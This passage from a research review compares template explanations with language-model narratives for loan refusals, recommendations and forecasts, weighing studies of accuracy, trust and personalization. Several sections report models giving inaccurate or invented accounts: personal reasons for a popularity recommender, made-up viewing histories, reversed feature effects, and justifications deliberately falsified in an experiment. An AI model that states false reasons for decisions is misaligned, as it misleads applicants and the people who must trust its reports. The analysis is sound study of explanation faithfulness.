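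Lay people also rated the model's SHAP answers as less correct on average than the templates (3.29 against 3.91), though the difference was not significant. They still preferred the model's answers overall, including those about SHAP values. Some raters commented that a well-phrased answer with a flaw felt more helpful than a correct but dry one.

### How far to trust these ratings

The SHAP score was low partly because the explanation record was awkward. The original system had shown SHAP values as a bar chart and flipped its axis so that positive bars pointed toward a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes read the chart the usual way, for example by treating blue bars as negative. A record that used the words "raised" and "lowered" would have avoided the problem. A template program has an advantage here because a programmer only has to get the rule for reading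 the chart right once.

A more serious weakness is that the raters hardly agreed on which answers were correct. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For factual correctness, it was 0.018 among experts and 0.036 among lay people, even though the calculation used only the three most consistent raters in each group. Agreement on coherence and usefulness was much higher, between 0.42 and 0.56.

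The experts agreed most about correctness when rating the SHAP answers (agreement of 0.295), so their criticism of those answers is the most credible part of the result, but it comes from 20 ratings of five answers. The lay scores probably reflect more than correctness. Lay people gave the templates only 3.59 for correctness, although the experts found few errors in them, so they may have marked answers down for being hard to follow. A program that compared each answer with its record would have judged correctness better than either group.

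Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that some templates were technical and poorly polished, which may have made the model's answers look better by comparison. The SHAP charts also failed to load for some participants. Only three experts and four lay people rated all 20 conversations, so additional raters supplied the missing ratings.

### Wording, fit and information

Even reliable ratings would not reveal why people preferred the model's answers. Suppose the applicant in the constructed loan case asks, "Would a shorter loan have helped?" A badly written template might produce this reply:

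> Feature loan_duration (value 48) has a SHAP contribution of +0.24 to class default.

An editor could fix the wording:

> The length of your loan (48 months) raised your estimated risk the most.

This is easy to read, but it does not answer the question about a shorter loan. To answer that, the system needs the model's prediction for the same application with a shorter term, which the record does not contain.

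A language model could reply, "Yes, a shorter loan would have lowered your risk." This answer is pleasantly worded and fits the question, but nobody has run the risk model with a shorter loan to check whether it is true. A rater would probably still find the answer more useful than either template.

In Feustel and colleagues' study, the coherence rating comes closest to measuring fit, and the templates scored more than a point lower on it with both groups. The usefulness rating could reflect wording, fit or information, so it doesn't show which the templates lacked.

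### Why people prefer generated film recommendations

Studies of recommender systems mix these differences too. In *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations*, Albert, Balfroid and colleagues (2023) ran a small pilot in which 25 AI researchers compared three explanations of a recommended film. The first was a template, the second was a language model's rephrasing of that template, and the third was one the model wrote from a knowledge graph.

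Participants rated the graph version highest on all seven qualities, including trust, transparency and persuasiveness. They liked it mainly because it was often more detailed and more pleasant to read. But opinions varied widely, and Albert and colleagues warn that 25 participants are too few for firm conclusions.

Their printed example shows that the versions differed in more than style. The template recommended *The Hunger Games: Mockingjay – Part 1* because it came from the 2010s, like *A Quiet Place*. The graph for the same recommendation also included the previous film in the series and linked the series to adventure films, which a template could also have stated. Comparing the template with its rephrasing comes closer to isolating the effect of wording, although the models also tended to add facts they associated with the film titles. These facts were usually accurate, but Albert and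 colleagues suggest replacing titles with placeholders when an explanation should not contain added facts.

Sasai's *LLM-generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2025) summarizes a larger study by Lubos, Tran and colleagues, in which 97 people compared template explanations of film recommendations with versions that Llama 2 13B generated from the same input. They clearly preferred the model's versions and rated them higher on almost every measure, particularly creativity and detail, but gave their length a low rating. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) attributes the gains in trust and satisfaction in that study to both richer contextual information and more fluent wording.

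In one pair of texts from the study, the template recommended *Legends of the Fall* because the user liked romance, drama, war films and westerns, and because it resembled other films the user had liked. The model's version left out the westerns and the resemblance, and added a plot summary about "two brothers and their families", although the film is about three brothers. The reader got more detail about the film, some of it wrong, and less about why the system had recommended it.

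### A true reason with a low score

A reader may also prefer a personal reason when none exists. Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026) tested this in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* with three recommenders for music and films, one of which recommended the most popular items regardless of the user's tastes. They generated 7,500 explanations with templates and GPT-4.1 mini, then had the same model score them from 1 to 5.

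For the popularity recommender, the template explanation was that the item was popular. Readers gave this accurate explanation an average rating of 1.93 for music and 2.34 for films. When the language model also received the user's tastes and history, its explanations had average ratings between 4.03 and 4.18. These explanations linked the item to the user's preferences, which the recommender had not used.

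The transparency scores are the most worrying. They were supposed to measure how well an explanation conveyed the reasoning behind a recommendation. For music, the template's true statement scored 1.01, close to the minimum, while the model's personalized reasons scored between 3.40 and 3.71. The judge had seen the user's profile but not how the recommender worked, so it could not tell that those reasons were false. The "accuracy" score could not detect false reasons either, because it measured agreement with the user's known tastes.

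Oshchepkov and Tommasel also provide a fairly clean comparison of wording, because two of their prompts contained the same information but only one asked the model to write like a critic in a newsletter. The critic's voice raised persuasiveness scores by about 0.3 points and slightly lowered transparency scores. For the popularity recommender, adding the user's profile to a bare prompt raised the average score by 1 to 1.5 points, so information that seemed relevant had a much larger effect than tone. A language model gave these scores to text from its own model family, and people might weigh tone differently.

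In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a larger and a smaller model both justified recommendations with an invented viewing history or favorite genre when the prompt did not describe the user's preferences. Silva (2025) found that people were more satisfied with recommendations from a language model than with random ones, but that the model's explanations often failed tests of faithfulness to its reasoning.

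### High scores without a record

The same problem affects narratives about predictions. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the language model, the prompt and the explanation record, which came from SHAP or LIME or was left out. Two language models scored each text from 1 to 5.

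Explanations written from a SHAP or LIME record were rated 4.28 on average, and those written without one were rated 4.24. The record slightly improved the texts' relevance to experts, from 3.78 to almost 4, but did not significantly change the other ratings. The choice of language model affected ratings far more, with averages from 3.90 for Llama 3 8B to 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1.

When the prompt had no record of how the forecaster used its inputs, it contained the forecast, the input values and some statistics on the forecaster's past accuracy. From these, the language model could generate the explanation that high consumption last week had pushed the forecast up. That may be a good guess, but nothing in the prompt could confirm it. These explanations still scored 4.49 for accuracy, almost the same as those written with a record. A bank that chose its system by such scores could conclude that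 it did not need to compute SHAP values.

Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the quality of the explanations but not whether anyone made better decisions with them.

### The placebo narrative

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested whether such narratives help with tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about forecasts for 60 weeks, and the same two models then stood in for human readers. The table shows the percentage of their answers that were correct with and without a narrative. In these comparisons, the models also saw the forecast, its inputs and the SHAP values, and usually statistics on past accuracy.

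| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Predict how changed inputs would move the forecast | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Judge the size of the error after five solved examples | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognize a reliable forecast | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Recognize an unreliable forecast | 30.0 | 15.0 |

(In the third task, the narratives accompanied the examples, not the new case.) Only the drop in the last row was statistically significant.

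A further experiment used a placebo, a narrative written about a different week. On the first task, the judges were right 45.0% of the time without a narrative, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo. Their average confidence on a 5-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content.

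The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The placebo's effect on confidence was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and all the differences were small. The result is compatible with a real narrative raising confidence somewhat more than a placebo.

The task was also a poor test of usefulness. The judges had to put each error into one of four size ranges without seeing the household's actual consumption, and even an excellent narrative cannot help if the prompt contains too little to answer the question. Of the 60 errors, 29 fell into the same range, so someone who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the judges in any condition.

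The unreliable forecasts provide stronger evidence. To produce them, the researchers altered the household's past consumption to make it implausibly low in the cold season and high in the warm season, then reran the forecaster and the explanation method. The language models wrote narratives that described the new records as if nothing were wrong, and the judges then spotted half as many of the unreliable forecasts.

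If a clerk entered an applicant's monthly income as their yearly income, the score would be wrong, but a narrative could still give a smooth and perfectly faithful account of it. A template could too, though *Quality Without Usefulness* did not test one. Lukassen and colleagues suggest placing a separate warning before the explanation when the inputs look unlike the training data. A bank could add that warning to either kind of letter.

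All of these readers were language models, so the results do not show how people would react. The experiments also used only two models, both now old.

### When people make the decisions

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 320 people. Each participant judged 20 cases, deciding either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters of them also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The predictions were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the dataset and the prompt.

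The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right, but people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The increase for the persuasive style was borderline, and the extreme style seems to have put some people off.

Relying more on GPT-4o did not improve people's accuracy, even though it is usually right. An analysis suggests that this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People were better at telling when to ignore GPT-4o without an explanation. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs replication.

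iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a similar result from an experiment with real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. Evaluators made better decisions with a language model's recommendations alone than without AI. Adding narrative explanations made them more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions.

Both experiments compared giving people a narrative with giving them no explanation, so they do not show that a template would have done better. A plain reason may also encourage people to follow a wrong prediction. The experiments do show that a bank should not treat its loan officers' willingness to follow a system as evidence that the explanations help.

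Satisfaction is also a poor guide to behavior. In *Less or More* (2025), 44 people received recommendations on very small screens. Structured explanations made them more likely to accept the recommendations than unstructured ones did, but less satisfied.

These results are compatible with the survey by Martens and colleagues, in which stories helped lay people understand a credit decision much better than a plot of SHAP values did. Martens and colleagues asked people what they could tell about the decision from the explanation, whereas Marusich and colleagues asked people to decide whether the prediction was right. A narrative can make a model's reasons clear without helping the reader see when its prediction is wrong.

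### Deliberately false reasons

Loan applicants usually don't decide whether to follow a prediction. For them, relying too much on an explanation means believing a false reason for a refusal and perhaps not challenging it.

In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), Sharma, Siu and colleagues tested whether people notice false reasons. They asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter getting help with headlines from a language model. Most of the model's suggestions came with a justification. For some, the researchers had told the model to give a false account of how it chose the headline.

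When participants rated the responses one at a time, they trusted those with false justifications about as much as the others. The average trust rating was close to 4 out of 5. When they compared responses side by side, they ranked those with deliberately false justifications lower. Applicants are in the first situation because they receive one letter and have nothing to compare it with.

The experiment used headlines, where a mistake does little harm, and asked people about trust instead of observing what they did. The supposedly honest justifications were also ordinary self-explanations, so some may have been false too. But *Quality Without Usefulness* cites related evidence from other settings, where Shymanski and colleagues found that people were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with ones they could act on.

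Conversation can increase the risk that people rely on an AI too much. Feustel and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaole He and colleagues that compared dashboards with two chat systems, one based on rules and one on a language model. The chat systems improved understanding and trust but also raised this risk. Because one of them was rule-based, free-form writing may not be the only cause, and people may also trust a system more simply because it answers them.

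People can still learn from talking to a system. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), one group saw SHAP explanations and then discussed them with a language model. Their accuracy at selecting the right predictive model rose from 48% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 36% to 32% in a group that saw LIME explanations without a discussion. Because the groups also saw different types of explanation, this comparison only suggests that the discussion helped.

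### What a better-written template could recover

None of these studies compared a carefully edited template with a narrative that contained exactly the same facts. A bank could do this by sending one group of applicants its current template letter, another an edited version and a third a checked narrative, then asking each applicant what had raised their risk and what they could change. Any difference in answers between the two template groups would come from the writing. The bank should also test the letters on volunteers, with an error planted in some of them, to see which version makes the error easiest to notice.

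An editor can probably recover most of what a template loses through its wording. Replacing "class default" with "risk of default" takes no language model, and a model that suggests better frames in advance cannot introduce an error into a letter unless a reviewer misses it. The frames should be clear, not more persuasive, since persuasive explanations did not improve anyone's decisions in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. (Repetition matters less in a letter than in a chat, because most applicants see only one.)

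A better template system can recover some of the fit that better sentences alone cannot. *TalkToModel* (2022) lets people question a predictive model in ordinary language, such as by asking whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction. The system identifies what the user is asking, with high accuracy according to its developers, and runs the matching analysis. Feustel and colleagues class it as template-based. A bank's system could use the same approach to recognize the question about a shorter loan, run the model with a shorter term and insert the result into a template.

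A template system cannot answer a question its designers did not expect. If an applicant asks whether to wait until a new job starts, a language model can at least discuss the question, while the template system has to pass it to staff. This limitation matters less in a mailed letter, where the bank chooses the questions in advance.

A template can supply missing information if the bank has it in a record or an approved source. This includes the fourth reason, the threshold for refusal and the tested effect of a shorter term. The bank can add these to the current letter without giving a language model any more freedom. But a template can't draw on general knowledge that nobody has put into it, so an applicant may miss a true and helpful remark that a model would have added.

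But some of the information that readers like in free-form explanations is made up. The popularity recommender did not tailor its suggestions to the user, so a template that gave a personal reason would have scored better only by misleading the user. In such cases, an honest explanation will be less satisfying, however well written.

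## Adapting an explanation to its reader while its facts stay fixed

Readers like free-form explanations partly because a language model can tailor the text to them, though it may make things up to do so. *Personalization* can involve answering the reader's own questions or changing an explanation's wording, length, technical level, selection of reasons or advice. Some of this needs only the facts already in the record, but some needs facts that someone has to find first.

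### Which changes need new facts

The table shows how the bank could adapt the letter for the constructed loan.

| Part | Change to the letter | New facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Checking balance" becomes "the money in your checking account" | None |
| Length | Three sentences about reasons become one | None |
| Technical level | "Raised your estimated risk the most" becomes "added 24 percentage points" | None |
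| Selection of reasons | The loan amount comes first because the applicant can change it | None |
| Advice | "Ask for a 24-month loan instead" | The model's prediction for a 24-month loan |
| Follow-up questions | "Would a co-signer help?" | The bank's rules on co-signers |

Changes that need no new facts can introduce errors. Simpler wording can turn "no known savings" into "no savings", and a shorter letter may leave out the savings entry, the only one in the applicant's favor. A more technical letter makes the applicant more likely to misread the 24 points as the effect of a shorter loan. If the loan amount comes first without its rank, the applicant will probably assume it mattered most.

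When the bank gives advice, a reader's circumstances can help it decide what to test, but they don't determine the result. For example, an applicant who needs a car for work may be unable to borrow less but willing to repay sooner, which is a good reason to test a shorter term.

### Four numbers for a reader's preferences

PONTE, the system by Vineis and colleagues that tags numbers in its text, turns personalization into a loop of writing, checking and feedback. It describes a reader's preferences with four numbers between 0 and 1:

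- *Technicality* runs from plain language to specialist terms and figures.
- *Verbosity* runs from clipped statements to full, connected prose.
- *Depth* runs from separate remarks about single features to an account of how they interact.
- *Actionability* runs from describing the decision to giving concrete steps for changing it.

The system works as follows:

1. It takes its starting numbers from a role, such as patient or clinician.
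2. A language model writes a narrative from these numbers, the prediction and an explanation record of SHAP values and counterfactuals. It has to tag the figures it uses. For background claims, the system can also retrieve passages from a chosen collection, such as medical papers.
3. A program compares the tagged figures with the record, with a tolerance of 0.05. It also checks that the narrative mentions every feature that the counterfactual changes.
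4. A language model scores the narrative on the four scales. The program rejects it if the scores are more than 0.2 from the target.
5. The writing model revises a rejected narrative, with up to 10 attempts.
6. The reader comments in ordinary language. Another call to a language model turns the comment into a number between −1 and 1 for each preference, and the program updates the profile.

The update rule is

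$$s_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\bigl(s_t+0.2\,\Delta_t\bigr),$$

where $s_t$ is the list of current preferences and $\Delta_t$ is the list of requested changes. The clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

Suppose the loan applicant's profile is 0.3 for technicality, 0.5 for verbosity, 0.4 for depth and 0.9 for actionability. The applicant writes, "Fewer numbers, please, and tell me what to do next." The language model translates this as (−1, 0, 0, +1). Technicality falls to 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Actionability would rise to 1.1, so the program clips it to 1. Verbosity and depth stay the same.

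The update doesn't change the record, but it can make the explanation require more facts that the record lacks. PONTE's record includes counterfactuals, which can support concrete steps. The constructed loan's record has only SHAP values, so an actionability of 1 would push the language model to invent advice. High depth causes a similar problem, because a table of individual contributions doesn't show how loan length and checking balance interact. A bank should therefore cap actionability and depth according to what its record contains, even if the reader wants more detail.

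### What PONTE's checks cover

Vineis and colleagues compared PONTE with a single draft written by the same language model from the same data. The table shows the share of narratives that passed each check, first for the single draft and then for PONTE.

| Task and model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
| Diabetes, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.39 → 0.94 |
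| Credit, Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.99 |
| Credit, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.86 → 0.99 |

The single drafts already had nearly all their tagged figures right, which fits earlier evidence that language models copy numbers well. The gains were larger in completeness and style. But PONTE rejects drafts that fail the same checks used to measure these gains, so some improvement was almost inevitable. Successful runs needed fewer than two refinement steps on average.

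"Faithfulness" also has a narrow meaning here. Like the placeholders described earlier, the tags don't cover the words around them, so the number check would miss wording that reverses the direction of a feature's effect. If the tolerance of 0.05 is an absolute difference, the check would also accept a contribution of −0.02 reported as +0.02. The completeness check is based on the counterfactual, so a narrative could omit the feature with the largest SHAP value and still pass.

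In the main human study, 17 people played roles such as loan applicant and bank officer. They rated the style of each narrative as low, medium or high on the four scales and judged its quality. Vineis and colleagues did not ask them about correctness, reasoning that the program had already guaranteed it. This meant that nobody checked the claims without tags.

The ratings matched the intended style fairly well, with agreement scores of 0.86 for technicality, 0.78 for verbosity, 0.73 for actionability and 0.69 for depth. These scores are less impressive than they look, because someone who always answered "medium" would score at least 0.5. Actionability and depth scored lowest, and both concern content, which a reader can't judge from vocabulary or length alone.

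### Questions that go beyond the letter

Follow-up questions are the hardest part of personalization for templates because people can ask anything. The question-answering system TalkToModel avoids much of this problem by using a language model to interpret questions but not to write answers (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*). The language model translates each question into a command, with restricted decoding to keep the command valid. A program then runs the command, and templates turn the result into a reply.

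The applicant's question about a shorter loan, for example, would become a command that changes the loan length and requests a new prediction. A follow-up such as "What if it were 36 months?" also works, because a command can refer to the previous question.

The commands cover 30 of 31 standard questions that other researchers had collected from interviews with designers of AI products. However, the best language model translated only 63.5% of test questions about German Credit and 76.8% of those about diabetes into exactly the right command. It did worse when a question required a combination of operations that its training examples lacked. Newer models should do better, but a mistranslation still produces a correct answer to the wrong question. TalkToModel's replies therefore repeat the conditions they apply to, such as "age greater than 30", which gives the reader a chance to notice the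 error.

The approach helped people find answers. Slack and colleagues had 45 healthcare workers answer questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and with a dashboard. With TalkToModel, they attempted 86.2% of the questions and got 91.8% of those right, so they answered about 79% of all questions correctly, compared with about 49% with the dashboard. Both tools could answer every question in the test, so the study does not show what happens when someone asks a question outside TalkToModel's range.

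EMCEE, the system in *Conversational Explanations*, lets a language model write the answers as well. Its developers had the model LLaVA-1.5 generate practice conversations about explanations of image classifiers. A detector removed answers it classified as false, and the developers trained the model on the rest, repeating the process five times. The detector correctly classified 79.5% of test statements, and it filtered only the training data, not the answers users received.

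The experiment assigned 60 people to talk with EMCEE, talk with the original LLaVA-1.5, or reread the explanations for 15 minutes. Before and afterward, they saw explanations of three classifiers' identical decisions and tried to pick the most accurate classifier. Averaged over four explanation methods, accuracy rose from 46% to 67% with EMCEE, from 46% to 54% with LLaVA-1.5, and from 45% to 47% with rereading. This is better evidence that discussion helps than the comparison between SHAP and LIME groups described earlier, although only five people were in each combination of condition and explanation method.

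The participants asked 358 questions. Of these, 87 were about general concepts, such as what a deep learning model is, and 168 were about the explanation in front of them. The other 103 went beyond that explanation, such as what would happen if part of an animal were hidden. A bank could prepare answers to the general questions and use its record to answer many of those about a given explanation. Questions that go beyond the explanation often require running the model again, as in TalkToModel.

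Annotators who checked 30 of EMCEE's answers found 80% to 87% factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for LLaVA-1.5. Despite EMCEE's errors, its users' trust in the explanations rose by about 0.9 points on a 7-point scale. The detector checked for false statements about machine learning but not for answers that contradict the explanation under discussion, so a chatbot trained this way could define a SHAP value correctly and still misread the applicant's table.

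*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the comparison of dashboards and chat systems mentioned earlier. In the study, 306 people judged loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. When a person's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, people who got no explanation kept their answer 57% of the time. The figure was 29% with a dashboard, 23% with a rule-based chat and 11% with a chat run by GPT-4. The two chat groups did not differ significantly, but the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group.

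The rule-based chat did not differ significantly from the dashboard on understanding, although the paper's abstract credits the chat with improving it. The features people named as important matched the model's ranking less well in the GPT-4 group than in the other groups with explanations. This is an imperfect measure of understanding, because people named the features behind their own decisions. Another version of the rule-based chat steered each person toward the three features they had originally relied on, but this had no significant effect on trust or appropriate reliance.

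### Individual traits and broader roles

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) ask in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* whether personalization is a "rabbit hole". They had 149 people review online comments that a classifier had labeled toxic or non-toxic, with the words that most influenced each label highlighted. They tested whether age, gender, experience with AI or five personality traits predicted people's engagement, trust or understanding.

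Few of the reader characteristics that Nimmo and colleagues studied made a difference. Older people and people more open to new ideas scored lower on a test of how the system worked. People 20 years older scored about 1.1 points lower out of 15, on average, and all the characteristics together explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores. The link with openness may be a measurement error, because the short questionnaire measures openness poorly. Nimmo and colleagues recommend first meeting the needs of larger groups, such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators.

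Everyone in this study saw the same kind of explanation, so it did not test tailored ones. It shows that most of these traits would be little help to a designer deciding how to tailor an explanation. It is weaker evidence about expertise, since nearly all the participants had little experience with AI.

The best evidence for the other side comes from a tutoring system. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports that explanations of the system's hints helped less conscientious students learn but did not help more conscientious ones. Students who disliked demanding mental tasks also paid less attention to the explanations. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) therefore recruited students who were less conscientious and disliked such tasks, and changed how the explanations were delivered. The first page of the explanation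 opened automatically with each hint, and students who tried to close it within 27 seconds saw a message encouraging them to keep reading.

Students with this version looked at the explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for similar students with the original version. They also learned more. Both versions used the same explanations, so this kind of personalization adds no risk of false content. But Bahel and colleagues analyzed only 36 students and did not test the new version on students with other traits, so opening the page for everyone might have worked as well.

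Readers' roles are easier to identify than their personality traits, and some evidence suggests that they matter. Bahel and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations than clinicians did. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people with less experience of such explanations gained more from text that a language model had added to charts. A bank could reasonably start with one letter for applicants and a more technical one for loan officers, then let either reader ask for more or less detail.

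Language models don't always write for the reader specified in the prompt. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking a 2023 version of GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for people with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Raters who saw only the text identified the intended level 50% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. For 40 questions, the researchers also collected explanations from websites suited to each level, and raters identified the intended level for 79% of those. Most of GPT-4's explanations seemed to be at high school level, whatever level the prompt requested. In a second study, people found GPT-4's explanations 20% less suited to their needs than the collected ones.

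*Mind the Prompt* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations of task plans in construction, where readers matched the text to the intended profile in 49.8% of responses. A bank that offers a "simple" and an "expert" letter should therefore check that readers can tell them apart. If they can't, personalization adds chances for error without giving anyone a more suitable letter.

### Satisfaction and understanding

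A reader may like a tailored explanation without understanding the decision any better. In the study by Nimmo and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.014, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Trust correlated weakly with those ratings (0.204) and hardly at all with test scores (0.029).

Some positive results are hard to interpret because they rely on readers' own ratings. The added text in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on a 5-point scale, and the increase in trust appeared to come through perceived understanding. The ratings don't measure whether readers could use the charts correctly. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) uses a more direct test, asking people to predict a model's outputs before and after talking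 with a system about the model.

A driving experiment shows what can happen when a system adapts only to what people like. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each intersection, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognize clues in the explanations that revealed the errors.

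In a first study with 30 people, sentences were the most popular format and led to the fewest mistakes, so preference and performance often coincide, though they did not for everyone. In a second study, people made fewer mistakes when the system balanced the formats they liked with the formats they used well than when it followed their preferences alone. PONTE's feedback loop corresponds to following preferences alone. If an applicant asks for a shorter letter and then no longer knows what raised their risk, the program still counts the update as a success. Asking the applicant one factual question, such as which reason mattered most, would catch this.

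### When the profile changes the answer

Everything a system puts in the prompt about the reader can also influence what the language model states as fact. In the audit of narratives, for example, stating that a student had poor health led one model to bring up health as a reason. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, study the same risk with users' past conversations. They count a *personalization-induced hallucination* when a model answers a question correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it:

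$$\mathrm{Hall}(x,u)=\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y(x,u)\neq y^{*}\ \text{and}\ \hat y(x)=y^{*}\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is the question, $u$ is the information about the user, $\hat y$ is the model's most likely answer and $y^{*}$ is the correct one. This measure covers only harm, since it excludes questions that the history helps a model answer.

A simulation measured the overall effect by having small language models play learners and question larger models about facts the learners had not known. The learners' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had a user's history in its prompt. The teachers were small or medium-sized models that are now well out of date, and no people took part, so the figure is a poor guide to how a current system would affect its users. A user's history could still plausibly distort a loan letter. If an applicant has repeatedly complained about being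 refused for low income, a model with that history may cite income even when the record doesn't.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues propose a correction inside the model. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity and estimates the risk that the history is distorting a factual answer. If the risk is high, the strictest version of the method removes the change the history caused at that point. The correction requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

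To separate the record's influence from that of the reader's profile, a bank can simply have the model write the reasons from the record alone, then give it the profile only when it rewrites them. The rewrite can still introduce errors, so the bank has to check the rewritten letter against the record as well. It can also generate letters from the same record for several profiles and compare their claims. The bank may allow the letters to mention different reasons, but any difference in a value, direction or rank is an error.

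## Choosing how much freedom to allow

A bank planning its refusal letters has to decide which parts a program will fill with fixed wording and which parts a language model may write. For example, the reasons could come from a template, the background from an approved guideline, and the introduction from a language model.

### Five questions for each part of the text

1. Who relies on the explanation, and for what? An applicant may use a stated reason to correct a mistake, challenge the refusal or apply again, while a doctor may use one to decide whether to believe a risk score. The use determines what the text must be true to. Someone who wants to reapply, for example, needs a tested claim about the model.
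2. What does a false reason cost? If it could cost someone money, medical treatment or the chance to challenge a decision, a program should supply every value, direction and rank. If the worst result is a dull evening, a language model can write more of the text.
3. Is there a record to check against? If there isn't, the designer can often create one by rerunning the model with changed inputs. Without a record, the text shouldn't claim to know why the model produced its output.
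4. How varied are the questions? Templates are enough if staff can list the questions in advance. If readers ask their own, a language model can interpret each question while a program finds the answer.
5. Who can notice an error? Applicants know their own income, but they cannot see how the model used it. The designer has to catch the errors that readers cannot see before the text goes out.

The answers can conflict, for example when people ask unpredictable questions about an important decision. In that case, how the system states reasons should depend on how much harm a false reason could do, and how it handles everything else should depend on how varied the questions are. Staff can take the questions that neither a program nor an approved source can answer.

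If the designer is unsure, starting with the stricter design is safer. When a template is too rigid, people call to ask what it means, but a fluent false reason may produce no complaints because readers believe it.

### How many letters would be wrong

The calculation below is illustrative. It uses two sign accuracies from the audit of 2,000 narratives, 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. Suppose each letter gives three reasons, and errors in them are independent. If $a$ is the share of reasons with the right direction, the share of letters with at least one reversed reason is

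$$1-a^3 .$$

This is about 4% for the more accurate model and 64% for the other. Suppose also that a checker catches 95% of the faulty letters and replaces them with a template. For 10,000 letters, the results would be:

| | 98.6% sign accuracy | 71.2% sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with a reversed reason | 414 | 6,391 |
| Faulty letters replaced by a template | 393 | 6,071 |
| Faulty letters sent | 21 | 320 |

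With the less accurate model, most applicants would get the template anyway and 320 would still get a false reason, so the bank would do better to send everyone the template. With the more accurate model, the checker makes the language model a realistic option. False alarms would do little harm. If the checker also rejected 2.5% of the sound letters, about 240 more applicants would get a plainer letter than necessary.

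Real errors are not independent, which changes these figures. At 98.6% accuracy, 10,000 letters contain about 420 reversed reasons. If no letter had more than one, 420 letters would be faulty, but if every faulty letter had three, only 140 would be.

Errors also cluster around particular facts. In the audit, GPT-4o mini nearly always reversed the effect of short work experience. Someone with such a fact in their record is almost certain to get a false reason, whatever the average error rate, and a second draft will probably repeat it. The average can also change with the type of case. On German Credit alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a sign accuracy of 98.0%, which would put a reversed reason in 5.9% of letters.

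The most serious problem arises when the checker makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose 207 of the 414 faulty letters contain a reversed reason that also looks right to the checker, so it catches only half of those 207. The bank would then send about 114 faulty letters instead of 21. A bank should therefore test its checker on surprising records as well as typical ones.

A template prevents errors in writing the letter, but not errors in the record. If the record is wrong for 200 of the 10,000 applicants, all 200 may get a false reason from either kind of letter, and the bank would gain more from fixing its data than from improving its checker. The choice of explanation method also matters, because SHAP and LIME can rank the same features differently, as they did in Pratama and Tseng's credit system, and a template would print either ranking.

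### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the act's Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

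It is unclear whether this right already applies. Article 86 applies from the act's general start date, August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that lawmakers kept this date when they amended the act in July.

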